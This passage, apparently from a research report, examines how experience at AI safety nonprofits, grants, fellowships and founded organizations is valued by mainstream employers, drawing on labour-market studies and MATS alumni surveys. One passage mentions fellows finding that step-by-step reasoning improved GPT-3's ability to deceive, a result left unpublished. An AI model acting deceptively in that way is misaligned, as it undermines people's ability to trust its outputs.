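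The 80% figure probably overstates the harm from failure itself. Partners at a prominent firm have few higher-ranked firms to move to, so even those who left by choice would often have moved to a lower-ranked one. Staff at an obscure nonprofit have little institutional prestige to lose. The finding about length of service may be more relevant to them, since someone who has spent ten years at one organization has little recent evidence of ability from anywhere else.

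Working for a famous employer doesn't guarantee an easy recovery from a layoff either. *The Aftermath of a Superstar Firm Collapse* (Barrios-Fernández, Harju and colleagues, 2024) studied people who lost their jobs when Nokia's mobile phone business declined between 2009 and 2012. Three years after the mass layoffs, they still earned less and were more often unemployed than similar Finnish workers who had lost jobs at other firms.

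### From nonprofits to companies

Most research on nonprofit pay measures what people earn while they work at a nonprofit, which answers only part of this section's question. *Is Compassion a Good Career Move?* (Johnston and Johnston, 2021) used American tax records to follow people who changed employers. The average nonprofit worker earned 5.5% less than the average worker at a company, but 80% of that gap came from differences between the workers. The rest, about 1% of pay, came from the nonprofits themselves. This pay penalty was much larger at traditional charities than at nonprofits that operate more like businesses.

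Ruhm and Borkoski found an 11% gap in weekly wages between nonprofits and companies, all of it due to the concentration of nonprofit jobs in low-paying industries. When they followed people who moved between the two, they estimated that nonprofit jobs paid 2–4% less. These modest figures suggest that people who move to a company don't usually take a large pay cut because of where they worked before. But such comparisons leave out nonprofit employees who applied to companies and never found a job at one.

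Zhao (2023), in *Are Women's and Men's Pay Increase Trajectories Different in Nonprofit and For-Profit*, found that in American human services, people who left nonprofits for companies tended to be those who were worse off at the nonprofit. If their pay is low after the move, the cause may be whatever held it down before. Simply comparing their pay with that of lifelong company staff would then exaggerate how much nonprofit work lowers later pay.

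None of this concerns organizations much like those in AI safety. American nonprofit workers are concentrated in health care, education and religious organizations, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonprofit earnings and sectoral employment in the United States since 1994* (2024). A nurse who moves from a nonprofit hospital to a commercial one does the same job under a familiar title. The registered plan for *NGO Experience and Employer Interest* describes a more direct test, an audit study that sends each job opening two applications, only one of which lists work for a non-governmental organization. That design would also capture rejections, which are missing from pay records.

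### How far this carries over to AI safety

The 17% figure from Denmark doesn't fit AI safety, because Danish start-ups tended to hire people who had already been earning less. Small AI safety organizations often compete with technology firms for staff, as METR's pay for infrastructure engineers suggests. The matched comparisons are more relevant, but strong candidates can't assume that their ability will make the loss smaller, because people with good alternatives give up more by turning them down. Danish postgraduates lost more than average, and German university graduates lost more than average in euros, almost €6,000 a year.

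Even the matched figures don't measure exit cost, which is what a person loses by moving from AI safety to a mainstream employer, compared with having been outside all along. They combine low pay at the small firm with what happened afterwards, and they include many people who never left small firms. Someone who knowingly accepts a lower salary at a nonprofit for three years loses income, but a later employer didn't cause that loss.

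Grant funding weakens the comparison with successful start-ups. Only 2% of Danish start-ups reached 50 employees before their fifth year, and most of those presumably had something customers wanted. An AI safety nonprofit that reaches 50 employees has persuaded donors, which a recruiter at a bank may find less impressive. So there is little reason to expect its staff to get the 2–4% gain.

Jobs funded by grants may be more or less secure than jobs funded by sales. A grant that covers several years protects an organization from a bad quarter, but a shorter one, like those behind Timaeus's contracts in early 2026, offers little protection. Organizations that share a funder can also run short of money at the same time, which would leave their staff competing for the same jobs. But a person who knows when a grant ends can start looking early. In Denmark the time out of work did far more damage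 than the closure itself, so a few months' notice could help a lot.

The Danish figures on employer size fit AI safety fairly well, since most of its small organizations have fewer than 50 employees, the threshold used in that data. The idea that small employers produce generalists without deep skills fits some of their staff better than others. Someone who handles hiring, accounts and events for eight people has the mixed experience that Sorenson and colleagues describe. A specialist researcher has the opposite problem, with skills that are deep but specific to the field.

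Strong demand for AI skills is the best reason to expect smaller losses than in Denmark, where unemployment accounted for most of the loss. A machine-learning engineer who can find another job within weeks would avoid much of it. But strong demand helps engineers more than policy researchers or operations staff, and it would have to last until the job ends. A fall in technology shares could reduce both donors' wealth and technology firms' hiring, so people could lose their jobs just when other jobs were scarce. Americans would also have less protection than the Danes had. Unemployment benefits and other state payments cut the Danish loss from 10% to about 5%, whereas American workers often lose their health insurance along with their job and may have to accept a worse offer sooner.

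## Do grants, fellowships and founding an organization count as work experience?

The start-up employees in those studies had an employer who chose them over other applicants, gave them tasks and could later describe how well they did them. Founders and people on independent grants have no such employer, and a fellow has a mentor for only a few months, so recruiters have to take more of what these candidates say on trust. *A study found corporate recruiters have a bias against ex-entrepreneurs* (Confino, 2024) quotes Jie Feng, a management professor at Rutgers University, who says recruiters assessing former founders rely on information that is "mostly self reported".

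Founders and grantees also choose their own titles. A recruiter may suspect that someone who has chosen to work without a boss will soon do so again. Evidence of success should ease a recruiter's doubts about an applicant's ability, but it may increase doubts about whether the applicant will stay.

Researchers have tested these doubts mainly on people who founded companies.

### Former founders get fewer interviews

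For *The Evaluation of Founder Failure and Success by Hiring Firms*, Botelho and Chang (2023) sent fictitious applications to 2,400 entry-level software engineering openings in six American metropolitan areas. They randomly assigned each opening one of three applicants. Smith School of Business' *How Much is the Experience of Female Founders Worth?* describes them as the technical co-founder of a failed start-up, the technical co-founder of a successful one, and an employee of a technology start-up. The applicants' skills and experience were otherwise similar.

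Founders received 43% fewer callbacks than the employee, and successful founders received 33% fewer than failed ones. The rates below are approximate because they are calculated from rounded estimates in Botelho and Chang's appendix.

| Applicant | All employers | Employers more than 10 years old | Employers up to 10 years old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up employee | 24% | 23% | 25% |
| Founder of a failed start-up | 16% | 14% | 19% |
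| Founder of a successful start-up | 11% | 7% | 16% |

Botelho and Chang conclude that the gap between founders and employees is mainly due to older employers. The gap was larger at older employers than at younger ones, especially for successful founders, but that difference is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Founders also did worse than employees when applying to younger firms, so someone who has founded an AI safety organization may be at a disadvantage at a young technology company too.

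Botelho and Chang think recruiters worried more about whether founders would fit in and stay than about their ability, because the failed founders did better than the successful ones. But a successful founder is an odd applicant for an entry-level job, and recruiters might respond differently if the same person applied for a senior one. The invented founders had also started only one company, soon after college. Botelho told Moser that another way to run the experiment might have been to use a 45-year-old or someone who had founded three companies.

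The comparison applicant had also worked at a start-up, so an unfamiliar employer doesn't explain the gap. This partly supports a reply to the 2022 forum question, whose writer preferred a project manager from an unknown company to its founder. The writer's reason was that founders choose their own titles, but the experiment points to a different reason. It also suggests that an engineer hired by an AI safety nonprofit could get a first interview more easily than its founder.

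Ding, Lee and Shapiro (2023) held the company's name constant more strictly in *Are entrepreneurs penalized during job searches?* They paid managers $15 each to compare four résumés for a managerial job, two from founders and two from executives such as chief operating officers. Each résumé's most recent company had the same name and location whether the applicant was presented as its founder or an executive, and every applicant had held that job for two and a half years. The 275 managers who passed the attention checks were 23–29% less likely to make a founder their first choice than an executive.

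The gap was about 60% among managers who had never thought of starting a company and smaller among those who had, particularly at small firms. In a second study, summarized by the Strategic Management Society, 325 business undergraduates rated similar résumés. Those who wanted to start companies rated founders higher on competence, leadership and impact. So a founder's reception depends partly on who reads the résumé.

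*A Founding Penalty*, by Olenka Kacperczyk and Peter Younkin, combined an audit study with a survey experiment. It found that having founded a company significantly reduced a man's chance of an interview, but women faced no comparable loss. Confino puts the reduction for former entrepreneurs at 35%, citing research from London Business School, where Kacperczyk works. In the survey, managers who hired for marketing jobs rated how strongly they would recommend interviewing a candidate on a seven-point scale. Male founders averaged 4.86, female founders 5.89, and people who had never founded anything 5.73.

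According to London Business School, personnel managers at large companies thought male founders were inflexible, unwilling to take orders and likely to leave. Kacperczyk and Younkin think stereotypes about women offset these worries about female founders. But neither Botelho and Chang nor Ding and colleagues found that the penalty differed between men and women. A study of LinkedIn careers described by Smith School of Business found the reverse at a later stage, with men up to 23% more likely than similar women to move up the hierarchy when they returned to employment. Women who start AI safety organizations therefore may not escape the penalty.

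Rutgers University's *Study Reveals Hiring Bias Against Former Business Owners* (2024) describes an experiment in which Feng and three colleagues showed invented résumés to 219 people with corporate recruiting experience. On average, these people were less likely to recommend former business owners, and the result was similar before and after the pandemic. Recruiters who were women, new to their company or had been entrepreneurs themselves were more willing to take a chance on former owners. Feng told Confino that newcomers had absorbed less of their company's usual way of thinking.

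In *Entrepreneurs not wanted*, Waddingham and Zachary (2023) surveyed more than 700 hiring professionals and found that former business owners were less likely to get interviews than other applicants, whether they had sold the business or closed it. Their chances got worse the longer they had been outside ordinary employment. Founders did better when applying for jobs with a lot of autonomy, such as business development, than for rule-bound jobs, such as legal compliance. Some recruiters also read a founder's experience very literally. For example, a former bakery owner who applied for an office job was told that the company wasn't hiring bakers.

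Some of these worries don't apply well to AI safety. Recruiters told Waddingham and Zachary that a former founder might start another company and take clients and staff along. A bank has little reason to fear this from someone who ran a research nonprofit, but it may suspect that the applicant sees the job as a way to earn money until the next grant arrives. That suspicion is reasonable if the applicant has spent years telling people that AI safety is the most important problem in the world.

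### Why founders can still earn more later

Despite the lower callback rates, some studies find that founders who return to employment earn more than people who never left. Gustavo Manso, a finance professor at Berkeley, analysed the earnings of more than 5,000 Americans between 1979 and 2012 (reported in Fortune, 2016). People typically earned less while self-employed, and most went back to a salaried job within two years. Yet those who had been self-employed at some point did better financially than those who never had. Ding and colleagues, however, report that people whose self-employment lasted less than two years earned at least as much as others, but not necessarily more.

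*Individual Entrepreneurial Exit and Earnings in Subsequent Paid Employment* (Luzzi and Sasson, 2016) found that former entrepreneurs in Norway earned more than matched employees, particularly if they joined highly innovative industries. The premium was larger for people whose firms had done well, but at the median, people whose firms had done badly faced no earnings penalty.

Founders with venture capital do better still. *Failing Just Fine* (Amornsiripanitch, Gompers and colleagues, 2022) measured the seniority of the jobs that these founders took afterwards. They returned to jobs about three years more senior than their peers' jobs, and even those whose companies had failed were more senior than their peers. In the 2023 version, the peers had attended colleges of the same tier, started in similar jobs and held similar positions just before the founders left to start their companies.

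In Belgium, by contrast, former entrepreneurs earned 27% less than matched employees five years after returning to employment, according to *The Long-Term Consequences of Entrepreneurship* (2022). About 60% of the gap came from working fewer hours, apparently by choice, and the rest from a lower wage rate. Employers' judgement might therefore explain about 11 percentage points of the gap. Swedish register data also show a lasting earnings penalty for highly educated entrepreneurs, who probably resemble AI safety researchers more than most entrepreneurs do.

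The length of time spent as a founder also matters, but differently for wages and interviews. *Experimenting with a career as an entrepreneur can cost you money*, from the French business school SKEMA, reports that people who gave up within one or two years lost about 10% of their wage, while those who lasted at least five years did not. But in the survey by Waddingham and Zachary, more time away meant a worse chance of an interview. Perhaps keeping a business going for five years shows ability that an employer will pay for, but only if the founder first gets an interview.

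Founders can get fewer callbacks and still earn more, because the two kinds of study measure different things. Botelho and Chang compared callbacks for invented applicants who were equally able but had different career histories. The earnings studies follow real people, and people who found companies differ from those who don't. The founders with venture capital were advancing faster than comparable graduates even before they founded a company. Comparing founders with people who held similar earlier jobs removes some of that advantage, but investors choose founders for qualities that don't appear in a career history.

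Real founders also don't have to apply for entry-level jobs through a website. Kolvereid and Hanssen found in *Income Penalties Associated with Entrepreneurs' Exit from Self-Employment* that Norwegians leaving self-employment could reduce their loss of income by going back to their original employer, who already knew how well they worked. In Portuguese data that Ding and colleagues discuss, former entrepreneurs enter at higher levels of the hierarchy, but at smaller firms. Botelho advises founders to use their networks, which can get them an interview that doesn't depend on how a recruiter reads their résumé.

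A lower callback rate also matters less if a person can keep applying. At a callback rate of 24%, an employee needs about 42 applications to get 10 callbacks. A founder, with 43% fewer callbacks, needs about 73. If each application is independent, 20 applications still give the founder a 95% chance of at least one callback, compared with more than 99% for the employee. Once hired, the founder may do the job well and earn accordingly. The main disadvantage could then be a longer search, which still matters because time out of work accounted for most of the lasting loss among Danish start-up employees.

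The results for venture-backed founders are the most encouraging for people who start AI safety organizations, but also the hardest to apply to their situation. Many technology recruiters know the leading venture capital firms and how few companies they fund, but may never have heard of the Long-Term Future Fund.

### Does a grant year look like a gap?

An independent grant could look like unemployment if the applicant leaves the year blank or describes it vaguely. Kroft, Lange and Notowidigdo (2013), in *Duration Dependence and Labor Market Conditions*, sent fictitious résumés to real openings in 100 American cities. The chance of a callback fell the longer the applicant had been unemployed, with most of the fall in the first eight months. A year-long grant would last longer than that. But the fictitious applicants had no work to report for the time they were unemployed, whereas a grantee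 can list a project, dates and a funder.

Employers also care why someone was away from ordinary employment. *From Opt Out to Blocked Out* (Weisshaar, 2018) compared parents who were employed, had lost their jobs or had chosen to stay at home. About 15% of the employed parents got a callback, versus 9% of the unemployed and 5% of those who had stayed at home. Employers took the choice to leave as a sign of weaker commitment to work. A grantee has also chosen to leave ordinary employment, but for skilled work rather than for family, so the penalty is probably smaller.

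Unusual contracts don't always put employers off. In *Penalized or Protected?* (2016), the sociologist David Pedulla found limited evidence of a penalty for people who had worked through a temporary agency, while a year in a job far below their skills hurt applicants about as much as a year of unemployment. This suggests what someone did matters more than the form of the contract, which is moderately encouraging for grantees who spent the year on skilled work such as training neural networks, but less so for those who spent it reading. However, a temporary agency supervises its workers to some extent and can confirm that they turned up, while a grantee may have no one who can do the same.

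A series of short jobs can hurt an applicant. In *Frequent Job Changes Can Signal Poor Work Attitude and Reduce Employability* (2021), Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues varied how often fictitious applicants had changed jobs. Those who had changed jobs less often received substantially more callbacks, and personnel professionals rated them as more reliable and cooperative. A recruiter who knows that a fellowship has a fixed end date has no reason to blame the fellow for leaving after 12 weeks, but one who sees only the dates might.

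Self-employment without staff is probably the closest of these histories to a grant, though none matches exactly. In both, the person chooses the project, works without a manager and later describes the results themselves. Waddingham and Zachary found that recruiters had trouble judging how well people who had worked alone would perform with others. A grantee doesn't have a founder's reputation for wanting to be in charge, so the 43% drop in callbacks is probably too large an estimate for them. But they also have no customers or revenue to point to, and no experiment shows which difference matters more.

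### Two people who went back to ordinary jobs

Richard Möhn, a software developer in southern Japan, spent four years trying to become an alignment researcher, someone who studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. He had a bachelor's degree in computer science and worked part-time to help support himself. Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, funded him for nine months between January 2019 and January 2020. Möhn then applied to two grant funds, and both rejected him.

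He says his biggest strategic mistake was trying to produce results and get hired before he had learned enough machine learning. He also moved between unrelated projects, so he kept starting from scratch, and each job application could take him up to a week. After he gave up, he considered spending three months improving his machine-learning skills and then looking for engineering work in that area. But the pandemic had begun and he didn't want to risk going without an income, so he took a software job as soon as he could get one.

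Möhn returned to software after a period of funded research, so such a period doesn't necessarily keep someone from getting a software job. But he already knew the occupation, and his earlier skills could have got him the job whatever the employer thought of the research. He also had no funding left, so he couldn't wait for the kind of job he would have preferred, a disadvantage that a callback rate wouldn't measure.

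The second person, writing in the 2022 forum discussion, had left an IT start-up after only eight months. They then spent six months at the EA Hotel in Blackpool, England, which housed people working on effective altruist projects. There they worked on a project for AI Safety Camp, a programme in which teams of newcomers try out research. They kept the project from becoming too mathematical and put tidy code on GitHub, a code-sharing website, partly because they expected to look for a job again.

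Near the end of a research internship that went badly, they used a group chat to get an interview at a consultancy for web3 (internet services built on blockchains). In the interview they talked about what they had done at the hotel, and they got the job. The head of the consultancy even mentioned reinforcement learning, the subject of their project, on sales calls, but no client bought any.

This is a counterexample to the claim that outside employers never value such work. It fits the founder experiments well, because the applicant got the interview through a contact and didn't have to get past a recruiter who had seen only the résumé. It is weak evidence of how a bank would have treated the same application. Successful cases are also probably easier to find than failures, because someone who sends out 100 applications and hears nothing back has less reason to write a forum comment about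 it.

Both people found their jobs before ChatGPT came out. Recruiters now know much more about AI, which should make an AI safety project easier to explain. But far more applicants now have an AI project, and coding tools have made it easier to produce a tidy public repository, so the same portfolio might impress an employer less in 2026.

### A named fellowship or a solo grant?

Grantmakers select people, just as fellowships do, and some are very selective. But a fellowship looks more familiar to a mainstream recruiter because it has a name, a cohort, fixed dates and a mentor. In the screening formula, a mentor's reference makes the record less noisy, and a reputation for selectivity raises the recruiter's expectation of the group.

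The internship audit and the Pennsylvania experiment give some support for this, because employers responded to internships and favoured those at prestigious firms. A fellowship at Anthropic probably benefits from the company's name in the same way. MATS is well known inside AI safety, but a recruiter at an insurance company may not have heard of it and may have to rely on the mentor's name or the fellow's paper. Neither study included fellowships, so they don't measure how much employers value a place at MATS.

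*Reflections on my first year of AI safety research* describes a software engineer who received grants and took part in a fellowship. The engineer had three to four years' experience and little background in machine learning when a grant paid for a period of study. The engineer then joined MATS, and afterward received six months of funding for a research project with a collaborator. MATS didn't go especially well. The mentor's projects weren't ready when the fellows arrived. While they waited, the engineer and another fellow took a day or two to show that having GPT-3 reason step by step improved its ability to deceive. Their mentor asked them not to publish this because he feared it would help people make models more capable.

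If a solo grant led to an unpublished result like that, a recruiter could have almost nothing to look at. A fellow can still list the programme and ask the mentor for a reference. The engineer also met their later collaborator through MATS. On the funded project, the engineer struggled with the research but helped by taking over programming tasks, which freed the collaborator to do the analysis. A mainstream employer might value the programming more than the research, but would have to learn about it from the engineer or the collaborator.

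The engineer eventually joined the British government's AI task force. The task force was hiring people to work on AI safety, so this isn't evidence of recognition outside the field. It is also unclear from the hire whether the grant, the fellowship or the earlier software career helped most in getting the offer.

A selective fellowship on a résumé probably helps more than a grant in getting a first interview at a mainstream employer. But a grant can last longer, and sometimes that matters more. If a job requires three years' experience, a 12-week fellowship covers less than a tenth of that, even if the employer counts it in full. A year on a grant could cover a third if the employer accepts it as work. Employers are more likely to accept it if the grantee finished something substantial and someone else can confirm it, such as a contact at BlueDot who received weekly updates. A second or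 third fellowship would also add months, but a recruiter might start to wonder why none of them had led to a job.

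## Where do people go after AI safety fellowships and small organizations?

About one in nine people who do an AI safety fellowship go on to do another, according to Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, which traces 647 current and former fellows of nine programmes through their LinkedIn profiles. Clay picked programmes that he thought could lead straight to a job. Of the 647, 139 (21.5%) had done at least one other AI safety fellowship. This includes 12.4% who had done one before and 11.1% who did one afterwards, with a few doing both.

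The rates differed a lot between programmes. The table shows the five programmes with the most profiles, including GovAI, an AI policy research centre; ERA, a fellowship in Cambridge, England; and Talos Network, which prepares people for policy jobs in Europe.

| Fellowship | Profiles | Did another fellowship before | Did another fellowship after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 218 | 15.1% | 6.9% |
| GovAI | 118 | 12.7% | 10.2% |
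| ERA | 84 | 9.5% | 20.2% |
| Pivotal | 67 | 11.9% | 14.9% |
| Talos | 62 | 17.7% | 19.4% |
| All nine programmes | 647 | 12.4% | 11.1% |

Clay suggests that ERA partly serves as a feeder for other fellowships, and that people tend to reach MATS later. He doubts that second fellowships are efficient, since none of the nine programmes is much more senior than the rest. A commenter on his post was less worried, because some people may need six months of funding and mentoring to change careers while others need only three. This can't be resolved with LinkedIn data, because profiles don't show whether someone turned down a job for a second fellowship or had no other offer.

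The true shares are probably higher. Some of the 647 were still in their fellowship and hadn't had time to start another, and Clay notes that people are less likely to list less competitive programmes on LinkedIn.

### Estimates of how many stay in the field

Clay also estimated that about 80% of the fellows now work in AI safety, most of them at nonprofits. He did this quickly, using AI tools to extract the data and deciding who counted as working in AI safety by his own judgement rather than a formal definition. He calls the result directional. If it is roughly right, about 130 of the 647 fellows were not working in AI safety.

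When a reader asked how many worked at frontier AI companies, Clay put the share at 4.5%, or around 30 people, leaving out anyone explicitly on a safety team. Some of those 30 may still work on safety, because a job title often doesn't reveal the team. MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security* describes a former fellow who does safety research at Anthropic as a "Member of Technical Staff", a title that could also belong to someone building products. About 100 other people have left AI safety, but Clay doesn't break down where they went. They could be working at banks, studying for unrelated doctorates or looking for work.

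MATS surveyed its alumni in the first half of 2024 and received 72 replies, from 46% of the people in its first four cohorts (winter 2021–22 to summer 2023). Of those who replied, 78% were doing alignment work, 49% in a job or internship and 29% as independent researchers. One person (1.4%) reported working on AI capabilities, which means making AI systems more powerful, and two more gave that answer too late to be included in the statistics. Two of these three worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model. One of the two also did alignment work, and the third person was in an incubator for start-ups meant to improve AI safety, so a "capabilities" answer doesn't reliably show that someone has left the field.

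The survey results are more than two years old, but they cover job applications, which MATS's headline figures don't. Since the programme, 54% of respondents had applied for a job and got past the first round of interviews. Among those who gave details, 64% accepted an offer. Asked how the programme had helped in these hiring rounds, 49% said it had improved their research or technical skills and 38% that it had given them legible career capital. One former machine-learning engineer thought they would have improved more as an engineer by staying in their old job, where the technical problems were harder.

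The other 46% includes both people who never applied for anything and people who applied without success, so the 54% is not a success rate. The unsuccessful applicants matter most here, because an unfamiliar name on a résumé probably hurts most at the first screen. The 54% also combines safety jobs with all others, so it doesn't distinguish a respondent who impressed several AI safety nonprofits from one who impressed a bank.

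A smaller follow-up gives more detail about people who struggled. In 2024, 36 fellows stayed on for a four-month extension, and MATS heard from 18 of them about five months after it ended. Eleven were working full-time on AI safety, one was building skills in an industry job outside the field, and three had no paid work. Six were doing independent research, and several people were either doing this or between positions while they looked for something permanent. Most had wanted to join a frontier company, but MATS found no clear case of someone who had planned to do so and succeeded. One person did join such a company, in a technical role outside safety. MATS thought the people without work had lacked backup plans and some technical skills, and had found it hard to move from a supervised programme to an industry job.

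Eighteen people are too few to estimate a general rate, but their answers show that "working in AI safety" can include both salaried researchers and people living on a grant with no job offer.

MATS now counts 75% of its alumni as working in the field, according to its home page, *Launch your career in AI alignment & security*. An earlier version of the page gave 80%, when the programme had trained about 527 people rather than 631. More people may be leaving, recent fellows may not have found safety jobs yet, or MATS may have changed whom it counts. When MATS advertised its summer 2026 programme, it said the 80% covered people who had graduated before 2025, but the home page doesn't say whom the 75% covers.

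According to the same advertisement, 10% of the pre-2025 graduates had co-founded AI safety start-ups that were still active. If those companies close, these alumni could face the penalty that experiments have found for former founders.

Other programmes publish less information about where their fellows go. ERA has supported more than 200 fellows, and its *Alumni outcomes* names 27 who are working to reduce the risks of advanced AI. ERA listed them because they do that work, so 27 out of 200 is not a retention rate. The page also describes one fellow, Claire Dennis, who went on to GovAI and now works on AI governance at Microsoft. Microsoft is a mainstream employer, but her job there is close to her old field. She also had a master's degree from Princeton, so it isn't clear how much ERA or GovAI helped. GovAI's *DC Winter Fellowship 2027* lists government, think tanks, frontier AI companies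 and universities as alumni destinations, but doesn't give the share of alumni who went to each.

The MATS home page includes short biographies of a few people who have worked at several small organizations. Thomas Larsen went from MATS to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, left to found the Center for AI Policy, and is now a researcher at the AI Futures Project. Quentin Feuillade-Montixi did contract work for METR, co-founded a company called PRISM Eval and is now founding another. Both kept moving between small employers, as people who had joined small start-ups in Denmark tended to do. But MATS chose these biographies to attract applicants, so it was unlikely to include former fellows who took jobs outside AI safety, such as at an insurance company.

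### People missing from the counts

*The case for AI safety capacity-building work* describes a 2023 survey that can't show what happened to people who left the field, because it was unlikely to reach them. Coefficient Giving asked 329 people who already worked on catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, what had most influenced their careers. About 60% put a programme or organization that the funder supported among their top four influences. Coefficient Giving found some of the respondents through organizations that run such programmes.

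A survey of all alumni avoids this problem only if those who left the field are as likely to reply as those who stayed. This table shows a hypothetical programme with 200 alumni, of whom 50 (25%) have left. In every row, 100 alumni reply.

| Reply rate among the 150 who stayed | Reply rate among the 50 who left | Replies from people who left | Share who left, according to the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
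| 50% | 50% | 25 | 25% |
| 54% | 38% | 19 | 19% |
| 60% | 20% | 10 | 10% |
| 46% | 62% | 31 | 31% |

The overall response rate is 50% in every row, but the survey result ranges from 10% to 31%. The second and third rows seem the most realistic, since people who have left a field have less reason to answer its questionnaires. The last row is also possible, because someone without a job might reply hoping for help. In the 2024 MATS survey, 39% of respondents said they would benefit from job recommendations.

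The same reasoning applies to that survey's finding that 78% of respondents were still doing alignment work. Its 72 replies were a 46% response rate, which implies about 157 alumni, and 78% of 72 is 56 people. The share of all alumni still doing alignment work could therefore be anywhere from 36%, if everyone who didn't reply had left, to 90%, if none of them had. Neither extreme is likely, but the replies alone can't narrow the range.

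Clay's method relies on people listing the fellowship on LinkedIn rather than answering a questionnaire. MATS counted 446 fellows when it invited applications for summer 2026, so his 218 MATS profiles cover roughly half. A fellow who moves to a bank might delete a 12-week programme from their profile because it means nothing to recruiters there. Clay's data would then miss some of the people whose fellowship had the least value outside the field.

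Timing also affects these counts. A count taken during MATS fellows' funded extension would record them as still in the field before they had to look for a job. MATS reduced this problem in its 80% figure by counting only people who had graduated some time earlier.

### Staying by choice or for lack of offers

Suppose that 80% of alumni really do remain in AI safety. That still wouldn't show whether mainstream employers recognize their experience. Leaving aside people who leave without a job, the share who leave is a product of two numbers:

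share who leave = share who try to leave × share of those who succeed

A programme would report 80% retention whether 25% of its alumni tried to leave and 80% of those succeeded, or 80% tried and only 25% succeeded. Most alumni who wanted an outside job got one in the first case, but most did not in the second.

Some evidence suggests that many alumni stay in AI safety because they want to, and it seems unlikely that 80% of them are trying to leave. In the 2024 survey, 30% of alumni told MATS they would have done the programme without a stipend. People that committed may never apply to a bank, so their staying doesn't show how a bank would have treated them.

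Low retention would be just as hard to interpret, because people also leave when AI safety organizations won't hire them. In *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a January 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, MATS co-executive director Ryan Kidd said hiring managers had money and vacancies but found few applicants good enough. Teams were growing so fast that each new hire had to be worth the extra work for managers, some of whom already supervised 10 to 20 people. As a result, many people who had done some retraining still couldn't get a job in the field. MATS reached a similar conclusion from 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025, and attributed the problem to a shortage of senior researchers who could supervise junior ones.

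One respondent to the 2024 survey had been applying for safety jobs for years and found short-term grants too stressful. If that person took an ordinary software job, the programme's retention rate would fall, even if the software company ignored the fellowship. A high departure rate could therefore mean that outside employers are keen to hire former fellows, or that the field has too few jobs for them and they take whatever other work they can find.

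### Offers per application

The most useful figure would be the number of job offers per application among people seeking jobs with mainstream employers.

Several programmes could collect this data together. They would contact every former fellow one, three and five years after the fellowship and ask whether they had applied for jobs outside AI safety. Those who had would list the type of employer, the role and its seniority, how far they got, and any salary offered for each application. Ideally, people would record applications during their job search, since someone who eventually found a good job may forget earlier rejections. To deal with response bias, the programmes could pick a random sample of the people who didn't reply and put much more effort, and perhaps money, into reaching them.

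Suppose 80 people had tried to leave and each had sent 40 applications, for a total of 3,200. If 64 of those applications (2%) led to an offer, the 95% confidence interval for the offer rate would be about 1.5% to 2.5%, or somewhat wider because one person's applications tend to succeed or fail together. The researchers would need the same records from a comparison group, such as the applicants who narrowly missed a place, to interpret the rate.

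Researchers would also have to separate applications sent through a website from those that began with a personal contact. A person who gets a job through a friend may have made one application and received one offer, and a few such cases could make outside employers look far more welcoming to strangers than they are. Some people never apply because they expect rejection, so researchers would have to ask those who stayed whether they had considered leaving and what had stopped them.

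Former staff of small organizations that have closed would be particularly useful to study. When an organization closes, everyone has to look for work, including people who wanted to stay, so the results wouldn't depend on who chose to leave. Archived staff pages could supply a full list of names, and public career profiles could show where many of them went, even without a survey response. Researchers would still need to ask about applications, because some people would find another safety job without applying outside the field. They would also have to account for the possibility that organizations that close had weaker staff or a worse reputation than those that survive.

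## Which outside employers value which kinds of AI safety work?

Until someone collects those records of applications and offers, the best guide is to compare the tasks a person did at an AI safety organization with the tasks in the job they want. By that comparison, an evaluations engineer, who builds tests of what AI models can do, could move into many ordinary jobs, far more than an alignment theorist, who works mainly on mathematical arguments about how AI systems might behave.

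### How much of a skill carries over

Becker's distinction between general and specific training leaves out skills that are useful in some occupations and useless in others. Carpenters keep most of their skills if they become cabinet makers but very few if they become bakers. Gathmann and Schönberg (2008), in *How General is Human Capital?*, call these skills task-specific and measure how transferable they are between occupations.

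They used German surveys that asked employees which of 19 tasks they performed, such as repairing, teaching and planning. For each of 64 occupations, the answers give the share of workers who perform each task. For example, 91% of teachers teach or train people and 40% correct texts or data, while 88% of bakers make or install things and 34% train others. If *a* and *b* are the shares of workers who perform a given task in two occupations, the distance between the occupations is:

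distance = 1 − (sum of *a* × *b*) / √(sum of *a*² × sum of *b*²)

The sums run over all the tasks. The distance is 0 if the two occupations use the same tasks in the same proportions and 1 if they have no tasks in common. The average distance between occupations was 0.24. Printing and paper processing were 0.002 apart, and the most distant move was between banking and unskilled construction work.

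These hypothetical profiles show how the measure would apply to two people who want a job as a software developer:

| Task | Software developer | Evaluations engineer | Alignment theorist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing and testing code | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Running servers and data pipelines | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Designing experiments and analysing results | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Proving mathematical results | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
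| Writing papers or reports | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

For the engineer and the developer, the products add up to 1.84 and the squares to 2.36 and 1.67, so the distance is 1 − 1.84/1.985, or 0.07. For the theorist and the developer, the products add up to 0.53 and the squares to 1.70 and 1.67, so the distance is 1 − 0.53/1.685, or 0.69.

Gathmann and Schönberg assume that the share of task-specific skill a worker keeps falls steadily with the distance between occupations, reaching zero at 0.93, the largest distance in their data. On this assumption, the engineer would keep about 92% of their task-specific skill and the theorist about 26%. Three years at a nonprofit would then be equivalent to 2.8 years' experience of a developer's tasks for the engineer and 0.8 years for the theorist.

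Pay also depends on how different the new occupation is from the old one. Gathmann and Schönberg estimate that a graduate who loses a job after ten years in one occupation would earn 12.3% less in a similar occupation and 30.1% less in a very different one. The same estimates imply that after three years in their old occupations, the engineer would lose about 3.5% and the theorist about 8%, compared with finding another job in the same occupation. The actual losses may be larger, because the calculation leaves out how well a person suits the new work.

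People's career moves fit the theory. German workers moved to similar occupations much more often than they would have by chance, and graduates' moves were to more similar occupations as they gained experience. Graduates' old pay also predicted their new pay better when the two occupations were similar. The correlation was about 0.37 for the most similar tenth of moves and 0.15 for the most distant tenth. Some people may have chosen similar occupations because they liked the tasks they already did, but that wouldn't explain the difference in how well old pay predicted new pay.

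The data cover West German men between 1975 and 2001, so the percentages may not apply to people leaving AI safety today. The measure is still useful because, unlike Leung's measure of freelancers' careers, it compares the tasks in each job. So moving from safety evaluations to testing a bank's chatbot may count as a short move even if hardly anyone has made it.

### What job advertisements ask for

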